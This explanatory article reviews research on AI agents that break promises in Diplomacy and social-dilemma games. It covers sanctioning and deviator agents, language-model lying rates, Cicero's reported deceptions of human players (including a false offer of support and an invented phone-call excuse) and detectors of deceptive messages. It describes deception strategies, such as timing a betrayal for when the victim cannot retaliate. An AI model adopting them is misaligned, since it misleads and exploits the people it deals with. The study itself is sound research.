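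The penalty for breaking an agreement is also limited because only the victim responds. A Binary Negotiator playing Germany checks only its own agreements, so it will keep dealing with B after the attack on Brest. In principle, B can betray each of its six rivals once before it runs out of partners.

### Making the betrayer lose

Bachrach and Kramár call this kind of shunning a mild reaction. The *sanctioning agent* goes further. After player j betrays it, sanctioning agent i stops choosing the move with the highest value for itself and chooses the one with the highest score

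V_i − α × V_j.

The number α sets how much weight the agent gives to lowering the betrayer's chance of winning, relative to raising its own. When α is zero, the agent plays like an ordinary honest agent. As α grows without limit, the agent gives weight only to making the betrayer lose. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1, which weights the two aims equally.

Suppose B has betrayed A, and A is now choosing between two moves.

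| A's move | A's chance of winning | B's chance of winning | Score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a neutral centre | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Attack B | 0.17 | 0.10 | +0.07 |

A attacks, giving up 0.03 of its own chance of winning to lower B's by 0.15. It would make the same choice with any α above 0.2, because A loses one fifth as much as B does.

A uses the same score in negotiations to decide whether to offer peace and which of the available deals to choose, but not which deals to propose. If several players have betrayed A, it subtracts all of their chances from the score. A still keeps every agreement it makes.

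The seven players' chances add up to 1, so the 0.18 that A and B lose between them goes to the other five. If L is the combined chance of the players who have not betrayed A, the score with α = 1 equals 2V_A + L − 1. A therefore gives the loyal players' combined chance half as much weight as its own. If all six rivals have betrayed A, L is 0 and the score ranks A's moves exactly as V_A does. A then plays as if no one had betrayed it, because it can lower its rivals' combined chance only by raising its own.

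### How many players have to punish?

To test the two defences, Kramár and colleagues played one to six Conditional Deviators against defensive agents of a single type. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some mixtures beat them, but deviators could still have the advantage when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning agents did better. When they made up at least four of the seven players, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning agent.

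The number of sanctioning agents probably matters because the Conditional Deviator breaks its word so readily that it can make several enemies within a few turns when it plays against six of them. With only one sanctioning agent in the game, it makes at most one enemy.

When its partners all keep their word, a sanctioning agent never has a reason to punish them, so it plays just like a Baseline Negotiator and gets the full benefit of its agreements.

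These games show that punishment hurts an agent that breaks agreements, but they can't show whether the threat of it is a deterrent. The Conditional Deviator can't foresee the punishment, so it keeps breaking agreements even though doing so hurts its own results. Testing deterrence requires an opponent that can adapt.

### An agent that waits for the right moment

Kramár and colleagues therefore built the *Learned Deviator*. A sanctioning agent never stops punishing an agent that betrays it, so the Learned Deviator can betray each partner only once and must choose when. It keeps all its agreements until the first turn on which breaking one would gain it enough and its partners are too weak to retaliate effectively. From then on, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

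It measures the first condition by its deviation gain, which the paper calls φ. For the second, it uses a number called ψ. Suppose B is the Learned Deviator and A is the strongest of the players with whom B has an agreement this turn. Then

ψ = min(V_A, 1 − V_B − V_A),

where both values are B's estimates of the position after its best contract-breaking move. V_A is low if A will be too weak to retaliate. The other term, 1 − V_B − V_A, is the combined chance of the remaining five players. If that is low, A and B are the only serious contenders, so A is already doing all it can to stop B and a betrayal gives it little reason to change its play.

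B breaks its agreement if φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another. With invented thresholds of 0.04 for φ and 0.10 for ψ, B would decide as follows.

| | Mid-game | Late, A is weak | Late, A is the main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's chance if it keeps its word | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| B's chance if it breaks its word | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Deviation gain φ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| A's chance after the breach | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
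| Everyone else's chance after the breach | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| ψ | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| B's decision | Wait | Strike | Strike |

The mid-game column uses B's values from deal Y, which a Conditional Deviator would have broken at once. The Learned Deviator would also gain enough to break the deal, but it waits because A would still be strong enough to retaliate.

The agent learns only the two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues found them by grid search, trying many pairs and keeping the best. For each pair, they ran more than 40,000 games with one Learned Deviator and six sanctioning agents. The best pairs gave these results.

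| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over sanctioning agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The advantage is a ratio of win rates. Under Mutual Proposal, the Learned Deviator wins about 14.5% of games and each sanctioning agent about 14.3%, a difference of roughly one win in 400 games. Even that may be an overestimate, because picking the best of many pairs of thresholds favours lucky ones. If each pair had only slightly more than 40,000 games, the margin of error on the ratio would be nearly 3% either way, by a rough calculation. In any case, punishment has removed nearly all of the benefit of betrayal.

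The share of agreements kept makes the agent look more honest than the share of games without a betrayal would. A player that makes one agreement on each of a game's 100 turns and breaks only the last keeps 99% of its agreements but still betrays someone in that game. Under Propose-Choose, a rate of 99.7% could therefore mean a betrayal in as many as three games out of ten. Kramár and colleagues say only that the agent broke agreements in few games.

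The agent's honesty also depends on its opponents. It negotiates like a Conditional Deviator and uses the same calculation to look for profitable breaches, but two thresholds limit when it acts on them. The researchers tuned these thresholds against six players who never forget a betrayal. Against partners who never retaliate, the same search would probably have chosen thresholds that let the agent break its word as freely as the Conditional Deviator does. People who play Diplomacy also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the game rewards this because at some moments the victim can hardly respond.

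### Who pays for the punishment?

Brest is already lost by the time A punishes B, and attacking B lowers A's chance of winning from 0.20 to 0.17. A selfish player would take the neutral centre instead, so the threat is credible only because the researchers programmed A to carry it out.

The other five players gain 0.18 from A's attack, or 0.036 each on average, which is more than the 0.03 that A loses by attacking. Each of them wants B punished but would prefer that someone else do it. Economists call players who leave the punishing to others *second-order free riders*. A Baseline Negotiator in a group of sanctioning agents is one, since it benefits from their reputation for retaliating without having to retaliate itself. If enough players reason this way, nobody punishes betrayal and it becomes worthwhile again.

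Kramár and colleagues also examined what might happen if sanctioning agents could change their behaviour. Such agents are tempted to break agreements themselves, and to stop punishing others when punishing hurts their own results. Punishing hurts them more when many players break agreements, so broken agreements can make agents more tempted to stop punishing. The researchers conclude that a population of sanctioning agents is only *near* an equilibrium. In a full equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its behaviour, but here an agent can gain a little. Bachrach and Kramár warn in their summary that this could gradually erode cooperation.

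### Why the prisoner's dilemma is more stable

Kramár and colleagues contrast this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which can have a fully stable cooperative equilibrium, and cite Axelrod and Hamilton's 1981 work on the evolution of cooperation. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

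Suppose there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, so the game lasts five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 10 points each. If one defects from the start and the other responds by defecting in every later round, the first defector can expect 3 points in the first round and 1 point in each of about four more, or 7 in total. With these payoffs, the threat works if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

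The victim gives up nothing by carrying out this threat. If B is going to defect anyway, A gets 1 point for defecting and none for cooperating, so punishing B is also A's best move. In Diplomacy, however, a sanctioning agent often has to choose between punishing and playing its best move.

Betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma also leaves the victim as strong as before. The next round has the same payoffs, so the victim can retaliate in full. In Diplomacy, a successful betrayal takes centres from the victim, leaving it with fewer units to retaliate with.

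Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is less stable if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in that round, so both players defect. Since they will defect then anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Diplomacy has no fixed last turn, but the players can see when somebody is close to the 18 centres needed to win. The approaching end explains only part of the Learned Deviator's timing, since on average it broke agreements with 17 to 19 turns left, which is long enough for a strong victim to retaliate. Its victims' weakness probably mattered at least as much.

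Kramár and colleagues propose having the same players meet in several games, so that a betrayal on turn 93 has consequences in the next one. They also suggest trust and reputation systems, and something like courts to remedy broken contracts. They tested none of these, but researchers have since tried similar ideas on language models in simpler games.

### Do language models punish?

Nobody programs a language model with a value for α, so whether it will give up some of its own payoff to punish another player is an open question. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so the group did best if everyone gave everything, but each player did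 best by giving nothing. Players could join a group with sanctions, where they got 20 more tokens to spend on the other members. Each token spent either added one token to another member's payoff or removed three.

People in a similar experiment punished more than they rewarded, with 1.66 punishments for every reward. All nine models or model settings rewarded more than they punished, with 0.00 to 0.88 punishments per reward. Some of them cooperated well anyway. Llama-3.3-70B hardly ever punished anyone, yet it contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the human average of 18.3. The model with the highest ratio of punishments to rewards, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, contributed 12.6, and o1-mini contributed only 5.4.

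These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the game gave them little reason to build a reputation for punishing others. The experimenters changed every player's label each round, so a victim couldn't recognize a particular free rider in the next one. The players also made no promises, so the experiment measures willingness to punish selfishness in general rather than broken promises.

Models can retaliate when they know who wronged them. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two players repeatedly chose quantities, and the more either chose, the less each unit earned. Their combined profit was highest when each chose 3.75. When the researchers made one player jump to 5.625, the other responded with 5.0, although about 4.7 would have been its most profitable reply. By the game's profit formula, it gave up about 0.1 of a possible 22 points to hurt its opponent.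 Unlike a sanctioning agent, it forgave the opponent and returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut its quantity to 2.5.

The same agent also behaved like the Learned Deviator near the end, raising its quantity to 4.5 in round 9 and to its most profitable level, 5.25, in the final round. But not all agents turn selfish near the end. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round public goods game. The models did not defect in the last round, even when told which round it was. Teo attributes this to the models recalling a usual way of playing this type of game instead of working backwards from its end. If so, a threat of later punishment might not affect them much either, because a player has to look ahead to be deterred.

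Some newer models break their word at first but then mostly keep it. In each of ten rounds in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model announced their moves, chose them, and then rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. They saw their earlier ratings when planning the next move. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, where everyone is tempted to order the expensive meal, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and 12% to 28% after that. In a public goods game, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both went from breaking nearly all of their announcements to breaking fewer than 10%.

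In the restaurant game, however, GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round, and its copies' trust in each other stayed near the minimum. Distrust alone did not make them honest, and it may even have removed their reason to be, because a player that nobody believes gains nothing by telling the truth.

### Does a reputation help?

A Binary Negotiator's refusal to deal would hurt a betrayer more if the other players also refused, but they would have to know and care about the betrayal. Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models respond to this kind of information. They compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. In this table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

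| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single round | 0.07 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partners | 0.59 |
| New partners each round, whose recent moves are visible | 0.32 |
| The same, plus the records of those partners' earlier partners | 0.23 |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 0.70 |
| Enforced payments that depend on the players' moves | 0.80 |

A longer record made no clear difference with these models, and the average was slightly lower. In theory, a longer record should help, because it shows whether a player defected out of greed or to punish somebody. In the games with changing partners, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against players who had defected in the previous round. They did not reward cooperation, though, and were less cooperative towards players who had just cooperated than towards players with no record.

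Direct retaliation held up better in a simulation by Tewolde and colleagues, in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others. The average payoff in repeated games rose from 0.59 to 0.99. This looks more promising than the near-equilibrium in Diplomacy, but the simulation included only six ready-made models. None of them could stop punishing while otherwise behaving the same, which is the change that would undermine a population of sanctioning agents.

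In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents spread reputations themselves. In one of their games, a player can give up *c* to give another player a larger benefit *b*, and no two players meet twice, so a victim can never retaliate in person. The researchers proved that if only the two players involved know what happened, selfish players will never help each other. If recipients report publicly on how others treated them, cooperation can last in a game with no fixed end, as long as players value the next round at least *c*/*b* times as much as the present one. For example, if *c* is 1 and *b* is 4, they must value the next round at least a quarter as much as this one. Cooperation still isn't guaranteed, because players could also settle into ignoring the reports and never helping, and none would gain by changing course alone.

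In experiments with eight language models, public gossip increased cooperation, and players gradually stopped helping those who kept refusing to help. Agents could also discount false reports by comparing them with their own experience. That would be harder in Diplomacy, where France gains if it persuades Germany that England is a liar, whether or not that is true. Where players can't see one another's orders, they might also punish someone who kept every promise.

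*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, which Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues wrote during a workshop in June 2026, uses a game that is closer to Diplomacy because players attack each other. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini each control some industry and an army, and have about five neighbours whose resources they can see. A successful attack captures industry from a neighbour. Industry and armies also use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could regenerate the biosphere. On each turn, an agent can announce whether it will attack next turn, and whom. In some runs, agents also saw a summary of how truthful each neighbour's earlier announcements had been.

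With these records, the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out fell from 13% to zero. More of the biosphere also remained at the end.

| | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Biosphere left, no permission to lie | 40% | 54% |
| Biosphere left, explicit permission to lie | 46% | 61% |
| Agents surviving, no permission to lie | 26% | 32% |
| Agents surviving, explicit permission to lie | 40% | 47% |

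The records did not make the agents more honest overall. With or without them, about 44% of announcements were false when the prompt said nothing about lying, and about 65% when it allowed lying. The records did reduce *backstabbing*, where an agent promises not to attack anyone and then attacks, but this was already rare, at 0.4% to 2% of all announcements. In most lies, the agent threatened an attack and did not carry it out, or attacked a different neighbour from the one it had named.

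Bhandary and colleagues conclude that the agents tended to avoid outright betrayal, but that conclusion depends on how they count betrayal. An agent that names one neighbour as its target and attacks another misleads its victim about as badly as one that promises peace and then attacks. Allowing agents to lie doubled such attacks from 17% to 34% of announcements. The backstabbing rate is also a share of all announcements, including those that promised no peace. If only one announcement in ten were a promise of peace, a rate of 2% would mean that agents broke one such promise in five.

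It is also unclear whether fear of punishment produced the improvement. The number of attacks barely changed when agents could see the records, and the study doesn't report whether they attacked known liars more often than others. The evidence for fewer extinctions probably comes from a handful of runs, all with the same small model. A stronger test would compare accurate records with scrambled ones and count how often agents retaliate against the neighbours with the worst records.

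## How can a false promise be recognised in ordinary conversation?

To punish a broken promise, a player has to know what the other player promised. In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, every agreement was a set of allowed moves, so a program could check whether a player's orders complied with it. When players talk in ordinary language, someone first has to work out which orders a sentence commits the speaker to.

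### From a sentence to an order

In one game, England told Germany that Germany could take St Petersburg from Russia if it got into Sweden, and added, "I will support you there." England didn't specify which of its units would give the support or which German unit would receive it. A reader needs to see the board to know that England was promising to use its fleet in Norway to support a German fleet's move from the Skagerrak to Sweden.

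Players often leave gaps like these in their messages. For their 2024 study of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators translate 8,878 utterances from human games into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what, to whom and where. About half of the utterances (4,412) contained nothing about moves, and 3,868 left out something important, such as a unit's location or what the player was agreeing to. Only 598 contained all the necessary information.

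The researchers then trained a model to do the translation automatically. On a 0 to 100 scale for agreement with the annotators, a general-purpose translator scored 22.8. Training on Diplomacy messages and adding details such as who was writing to whom raised this to 66.6, which still leaves many errors. In one case, Italy promised to retreat from Serbia only if somebody dislodged its unit. The program mistranslated this as a promise to move to Serbia, and then counted the promise as broken.

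### How Cicero writes a message

Cicero works in the opposite direction, planning its orders first and then putting them into words. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) entered it in 40 games of an online league without telling its opponents which games included an AI. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents.

Its language model learned from 12.9 million messages that people had sent in 40,408 games. A model that only imitated those messages could write convincing promises that had nothing to do with the agent's next move. Cicero therefore gives the model an *intent*, which consists of planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. If Cicero is playing England and writing to France, it works as follows:

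1. Predict the other players' orders from the board and the conversations so far, using a version of Jacob and colleagues' human-anchored search.
2. Choose the orders for England that do best against those predictions.
3. List orders that France might plausibly write, and pick the ones that would help England most.
4. Have the language model write a message that fits both sets of orders.
5. Discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or are likely to hurt England's position.
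6. Return to step 1 whenever England sends or receives a message. When time runs out, play the latest plan.

To learn step 4, the language model needed examples of messages paired with the plans they expressed. The orders people played were a poor guide to those plans. If a player promised support and then attacked, pairing the promise with the attack would teach the model to promise support when it planned to attack.

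The researchers therefore built a second model to infer the orders that each message implied. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), members of the same team, explain in the paper's supplement how they kept most lies out of its training data. For each turn, they estimated how likely a player was to send a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next one, and they removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates. When the model labelled a message, they also added two invented lines in which both players confirmed their orders, so that the model would treat the plan as settled.

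In a small test, these labels matched the content of 97% of messages, compared with 77% for a simpler method. A false promise of support now carried the label "support", even if the sender later attacked. The language model could therefore learn to promise support when the plan included it.

### What did the honesty training guarantee?

Cicero's training made its messages likely to match the plan it had when it sent them. In 126 test positions, experts judged 93% of messages consistent with the plan before any filtering. In another test, the filter for contradictions caught 65% of known mismatches. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally contradicted its own plans.

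A message can also match the sender's plan when it is sent but become false later. If Cicero played England in the earlier Burgundy example, it could promise France support that it planned to give, then change its plan when Germany threatened Holland. It might write to France again, but its design doesn't require it to correct the promise.

Cicero does have a weak preference for keeping its word. When it chooses its final orders, it maximises

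u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a),

where u(a) is its expected score from orders a, on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would write those orders after the same conversation. Suppose a person would keep a certain promise 99% of the time, and Cicero is choosing between one set of orders that keeps it and one that breaks it. The second term favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × log 99, or about 0.014. Cicero will break the promise if doing so raises its expected score by more than that, which is about a tenth of an average player's score.

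In this respect Cicero resembles a Conditional Deviator with a small penalty for breaking its word. Like that agent, Cicero doesn't account for the loss of a partner's trust, because it doesn't model how its messages affect relationships over the rest of the game. But Cicero usually promises what it already plans to do, so it has less reason to break its promises.

Promises about later turns are backed by even less planning. Cicero's planner chooses orders only for the current turn, and a model of typical human play fills in the rest of the intent. If Cicero promises to stay out of the English Channel next year, it has no strategic plan for that year that could make the promise sincere.

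An intent also leaves out third parties. When Cicero writes to England, the intent contains orders for Cicero and England but not the attack that Cicero may have discussed with Germany. One of the filters makes Cicero less likely to reveal such an attack. It estimates how each of eight possible messages would change the recipient's orders and, if the differences are large enough, discards the three that are worst for Cicero. The researchers added this filter to stop Cicero from giving away its plans, not to select lies, but it could also favour a message that leaves the recipient unprepared.

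### Was Cicero lying?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In a Reddit question-and-answer session, Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero might change its planned moves but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disagreed after examining transcripts of Cicero's games. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea, and then offered England support there. After England accepted, Cicero wrote to Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him" (quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute).

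Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it had already planned the attack with Germany when it approached England.

The order of the messages is strong evidence that the offer to England was false when Cicero made it, but it isn't proof, because Cicero made a new plan after every message. It could have planned to help Germany, switched to supporting England when it made the offer, and switched back after England accepted. Two reversals in a few minutes seem unlikely, but the design allows them.

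The intent behind the offer to England would show which account is right. If it included an order to support England in the North Sea, Cicero's promise matched its plan and the plan changed later. If it didn't, the promise was false when Cicero sent it. Showing that Cicero chose the promise because it would mislead England would also require the other messages it considered and the filter's estimates of their effects. Without that evidence, it would remain possible that the language model made the false promise in error and the filters missed it.

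Even the more favourable account doesn't excuse the last message. By then Cicero had told Germany that England was counting on Cicero's support, and was urging Germany to attack anyway. If Cicero no longer planned to support England, it was letting England act on a belief that it had itself described to Germany. Wongkamjan and colleagues would count this as deception, because their definition includes undisclosed changes of plan.

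Park and colleagues' other examples need different evidence:

- **The demilitarised zone.** As France, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of units, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero's planned orders at the time of the agreement would show whether it meant to respect the zone that turn. They couldn't show whether it meant to do so in later turns, which it didn't plan.
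- **The attack on Russia.** As Austria, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. Cicero's forecasts could test this excuse. If they gave a Russian attack a high probability when Cicero chose its orders, the excuse has some basis. If not, the language model probably produced the kind of excuse that people give.
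- **The phone call.** After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it explained that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false whatever Cicero planned to do on the board, so a change of plan can't explain it. Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life, and they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce such errors.

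Part of the disagreement is about what deception means. Meta's team denied an intention to mislead. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, without requiring the AI to have beliefs or intentions. By that definition, a system that keeps making promises and then replanning could be deceptive even if every promise matched its plan when sent. According to SpaceDaily, Meta did not contest the claim about Cicero's deceptions in a statement to AFP, but called Cicero "purely a research project".

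Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero misled people, but selected examples don't show how often it did so or whether it did so more than human players.

### Comparing promises with orders

Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) looked for false promises in 24 games between people and copies of Cicero. For each turn, they compared players' plans before talking with their messages and final orders. People entered their initial plans through the game's interface, and the researchers recorded Cicero's intents directly.

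Their program extracts an order from each message in which a player makes a promise or accepts a proposal, and counts a broken commitment if the player's final list lacks that order. It also measures persuasion, which occurs when one player suggests an order that was not in a second player's initial plan and the second player then writes it.

Suppose France asks for support from the English army in Belgium, and England promises it. England's initial plan and final order can then combine in four ways.

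| England's initial plan | England's final order | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Support Holland | Support France | France persuaded England |
| Support France | Support France | England kept its word, but had planned to help anyway |
| Support France | Support Holland | England broke its word after changing its plan |
| Support Holland | Support Holland | England broke its word and may never have meant to keep it |

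The researchers didn't use the initial plans to sort breaches in this way. Even if they had, the last row wouldn't prove that England was lying, because England might have sincerely agreed to help France and then returned to its first plan. Proving a lie requires knowing what England planned when it made the promise. Cicero's intents can show this, but people's recorded plans can't, because they were entered only before the conversation.

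The results were as follows.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, but it wrote nearly twice as many messages per game. Each copy of Cicero had about 1.3 detected breaches per game, compared with 1.4 for each person.

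The program's false alarms make the comparison less reliable. In a sample of 4,792 messages, experts judged 28 deceptive. The program flagged 20 of these, a recall of 71%, but also flagged 19 others, so its precision was only 51%. These false alarms were 0.4% of the sample, which is large compared with the rates in the table. If the program makes such errors equally often for people and for Cicero, the true figures are closer to 0.7 breaches per game for Cicero and 1.4 for people. This rough calculation supports the researchers' conclusion that Cicero broke its word less often.

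The human players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They knew that some of their opponents were AI systems, which may have made them suspicious. They also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to each other. The researchers suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it didn't hold grudges.

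Some players broke promises that they had marked as true. One, playing France, agreed to keep Burgundy clear and then moved in. Another, playing England, said that the army in London would hold and then sent it to Edinburgh. These players may have changed their minds, as Meta's team said Cicero did.

The study's program can't detect several of the deceptions that Park and colleagues describe, so the study doesn't refute them. The program looks for missing orders, so it doesn't detect false alliances or invented phone calls. It also looks back only one message, so it can miss agreements that players reach over a longer conversation. In one case, it missed a breach in which Germany agreed to demilitarise its border with France and then moved into Ruhr.

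The program also can't warn anyone in time, because it needs the final orders.

### What would the sender gain from being believed?

In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan and colleagues describe a detector that needs only the message and the current position, so it could warn a player before the moves. Suppose player j proposes that player i write orders â_i, and promises to write orders â_j in return. Let a_i be what i would otherwise do, and a_j what j might do instead of keeping the promise. The detector uses Cicero's value function u to calculate the three quantities from the earlier Brest example:

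- **Bait** = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j), i's gain if j is honest (0.05 for France in that example).
- **Switch** = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j), i's loss if j breaks the promise (0.12 for France).
- **Edge** = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j), j's gain from being believed when it breaks the promise (0.06 for England).

The detector processes a message in four steps:

1. Translate the message into proposed orders, as in the 2024 study.
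2. Use Cicero's policy to choose what the recipient would otherwise do, and consider an alternative order for the sender.
3. Calculate the bait, switch and edge.
4. Combine these numbers with a numerical summary of the message's wording, and use a small neural network to classify the message as a lie or the truth.

None of the three quantities measures the sender's deviation gain. The edge compares what the sender gets from a betrayal when the victim believes the promise with what it gets when the victim doesn't, and leaves out what it would get by keeping its word. If keeping the peace were worth 0.21 to England, more than the 0.19 it gets by attacking an empty Brest, England would do better to keep its promise, even though its edge would still be 0.06. Adding the deviation gain might therefore help the detector recognise honest proposals that look suspicious.

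The researchers trained the network on messages from Peskov and colleagues' 12 games, in which senders had labelled their own lies. They tested it on 1,000 other messages from the same collection, including 80 lies. For comparison, they gave messages to Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose language model, along with the board and the orders that Cicero's silent policy predicted for the sender. In the "direct" version, the model classified the message as deceptive or not. In the "alignment" version, a message counted as deceptive if at least half of the orders promised in it differed from the predicted ones.

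| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based detector | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| The same, with proposals corrected by hand | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, direct judgment | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, alignment judgment | 14.7% | 6.5% |

The value-based detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal the program could translate into orders. Better translation would therefore help only a little.

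Llama's direct judgments were hardly better than chance. It flagged 45.5% of all messages, but only 8% were lies, so random flagging would have had a precision of about 8%. The predicted orders may have contributed to its errors, because they came from a policy that ignored the conversation. Promises are often useful because they change what players do, so Llama could misclassify an honest change of plan as a lie. This small model did badly with these instructions, but a stronger model might do much better.

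The detector's 95% precision is also uncertain, because it rests on only 20 flagged messages and the training and test messages may have come from the same games and players. On Meta's much larger collection of games, human reviewers checked flagged promises against the senders' final orders. They found that 72.7% of the detector's warnings were correct, compared with 28.2% for Llama's alignment judgments. The drop from 95% may partly reflect the different test, since the reviewers looked for broken promises rather than messages the senders considered lies. The review doesn't show how many deceptive messages the detector missed.

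A warning from this detector would still be worth heeding. Its precision is 72.7%, so a flagged promise has only about a 27% chance of being honest, well below the 58% that France needs in the Brest example. But the absence of a warning is little reassurance, because about 6% of the messages the detector didn't flag in the first test were lies, compared with 8% of all messages.

The researchers haven't tested the detector during live games, so it is unclear whether players would heed its warnings or make better decisions because of them. Deceptive players might also learn to avoid detection by making vague promises, since the detector can't calculate the value of a proposal that doesn't specify any orders.

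## Do language models keep their promises, and do they plan to break them?

Broken promises are easier to detect in simple games than in ordinary conversation, because each player announces one action and then chooses one, and a program can compare the two. Shi and colleagues tested nine language models in such games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026). On average, the models did not take the action they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios. Whether that rate is high depends on what the models had announced and what they could gain by doing something else.

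### Four ways to break an announcement

The researchers used six one-round games with three to five players. In one, players share a lake and each chooses to catch between zero and five fish. If the catch averages more than three fish per player, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Otherwise, each player keeps its catch.

Let a be the list of everyone's announced actions, a_−i the announcements of everyone except player i, and u_i player i's payoff. Player i's incentive to break its announcement is

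Γ_i(a) = max u_i(a_i′, a_−i) − u_i(a),

where the maximum is over all actions a_i′ open to player i. This is the deviation gain for an announcement that allows only one action, on the assumption that everyone else keeps their word. Kramár and colleagues' Conditional Deviator makes the same assumption about its partners. Γ is never negative, because the announced action is itself one of the options.

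Suppose A, B and C share the lake, which can support a total catch of 9. A has announced 2 fish, and B and C have announced 4 each. If all three keep their word, they catch 10, the lake collapses and A gets nothing. A does best by catching 1, which brings the total to 9 and gives A a payoff of 1. Its incentive to deviate is therefore 1 − 0 = 1.

The researchers sort broken announcements by their effect on the player and on the group, again assuming that the others keep theirs.

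| Class | Player's own payoff | Outcome for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Improves or stays the same |
| Selfish | Rises | Gets worse |
| Altruistic | Falls or stays the same | Improves |
| Sabotaging | Falls or stays the same | Gets worse or stays the same |

In the fishing game, the outcome for the group depends only on whether the lake survives. A's options are as follows.

| A's catch | Total catch | Lake | A's payoff | Class |
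|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Survives | 0 | Altruistic |
| 1 | 9 | Survives | 1 | Win-win |
| 2 | 10 | Collapses | 0 | Announcement kept |
| 3 to 5 | 11 to 13 | Collapses | 0 | No effect |

A win-win deviation is hardly a betrayal here, because B and C get their fish only if A catches less than it announced. Catching 3 or more makes no difference to anyone. The researchers leave those choices unclassified when they explain this example, but their formal definition counts them as sabotage. The four classes in the fishing results add up to all the broken announcements, so the researchers seem to have followed the definition in their counts, which means that some of the reported sabotage harmed nobody.

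### Why opportunities matter

Some games don't allow all four kinds of deviation. In this study's public goods game, the experimenters multiply the pool by 1.5, so with three players, a player who contributes a token gets only half a token back. A player who keeps the token is therefore half a token better off, and each of the others is half a token worse off. Every profitable deviation is selfish, so no model can make a win-win deviation.

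Shi and colleagues divide the number of deviations in each class by the number of scenarios where that class was possible, to compare models fairly. On average, the models took 72.9% of win-win opportunities, 38.4% of selfish ones, 27.7% of altruistic ones and 19.3% of sabotaging ones.

Models that break their announcements equally often can differ in how often they take selfish opportunities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B both broke 56.6% of their announcements. But Claude took 34% of its selfish opportunities and Qwen took 52%, according to *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that covers this study and two later ones.

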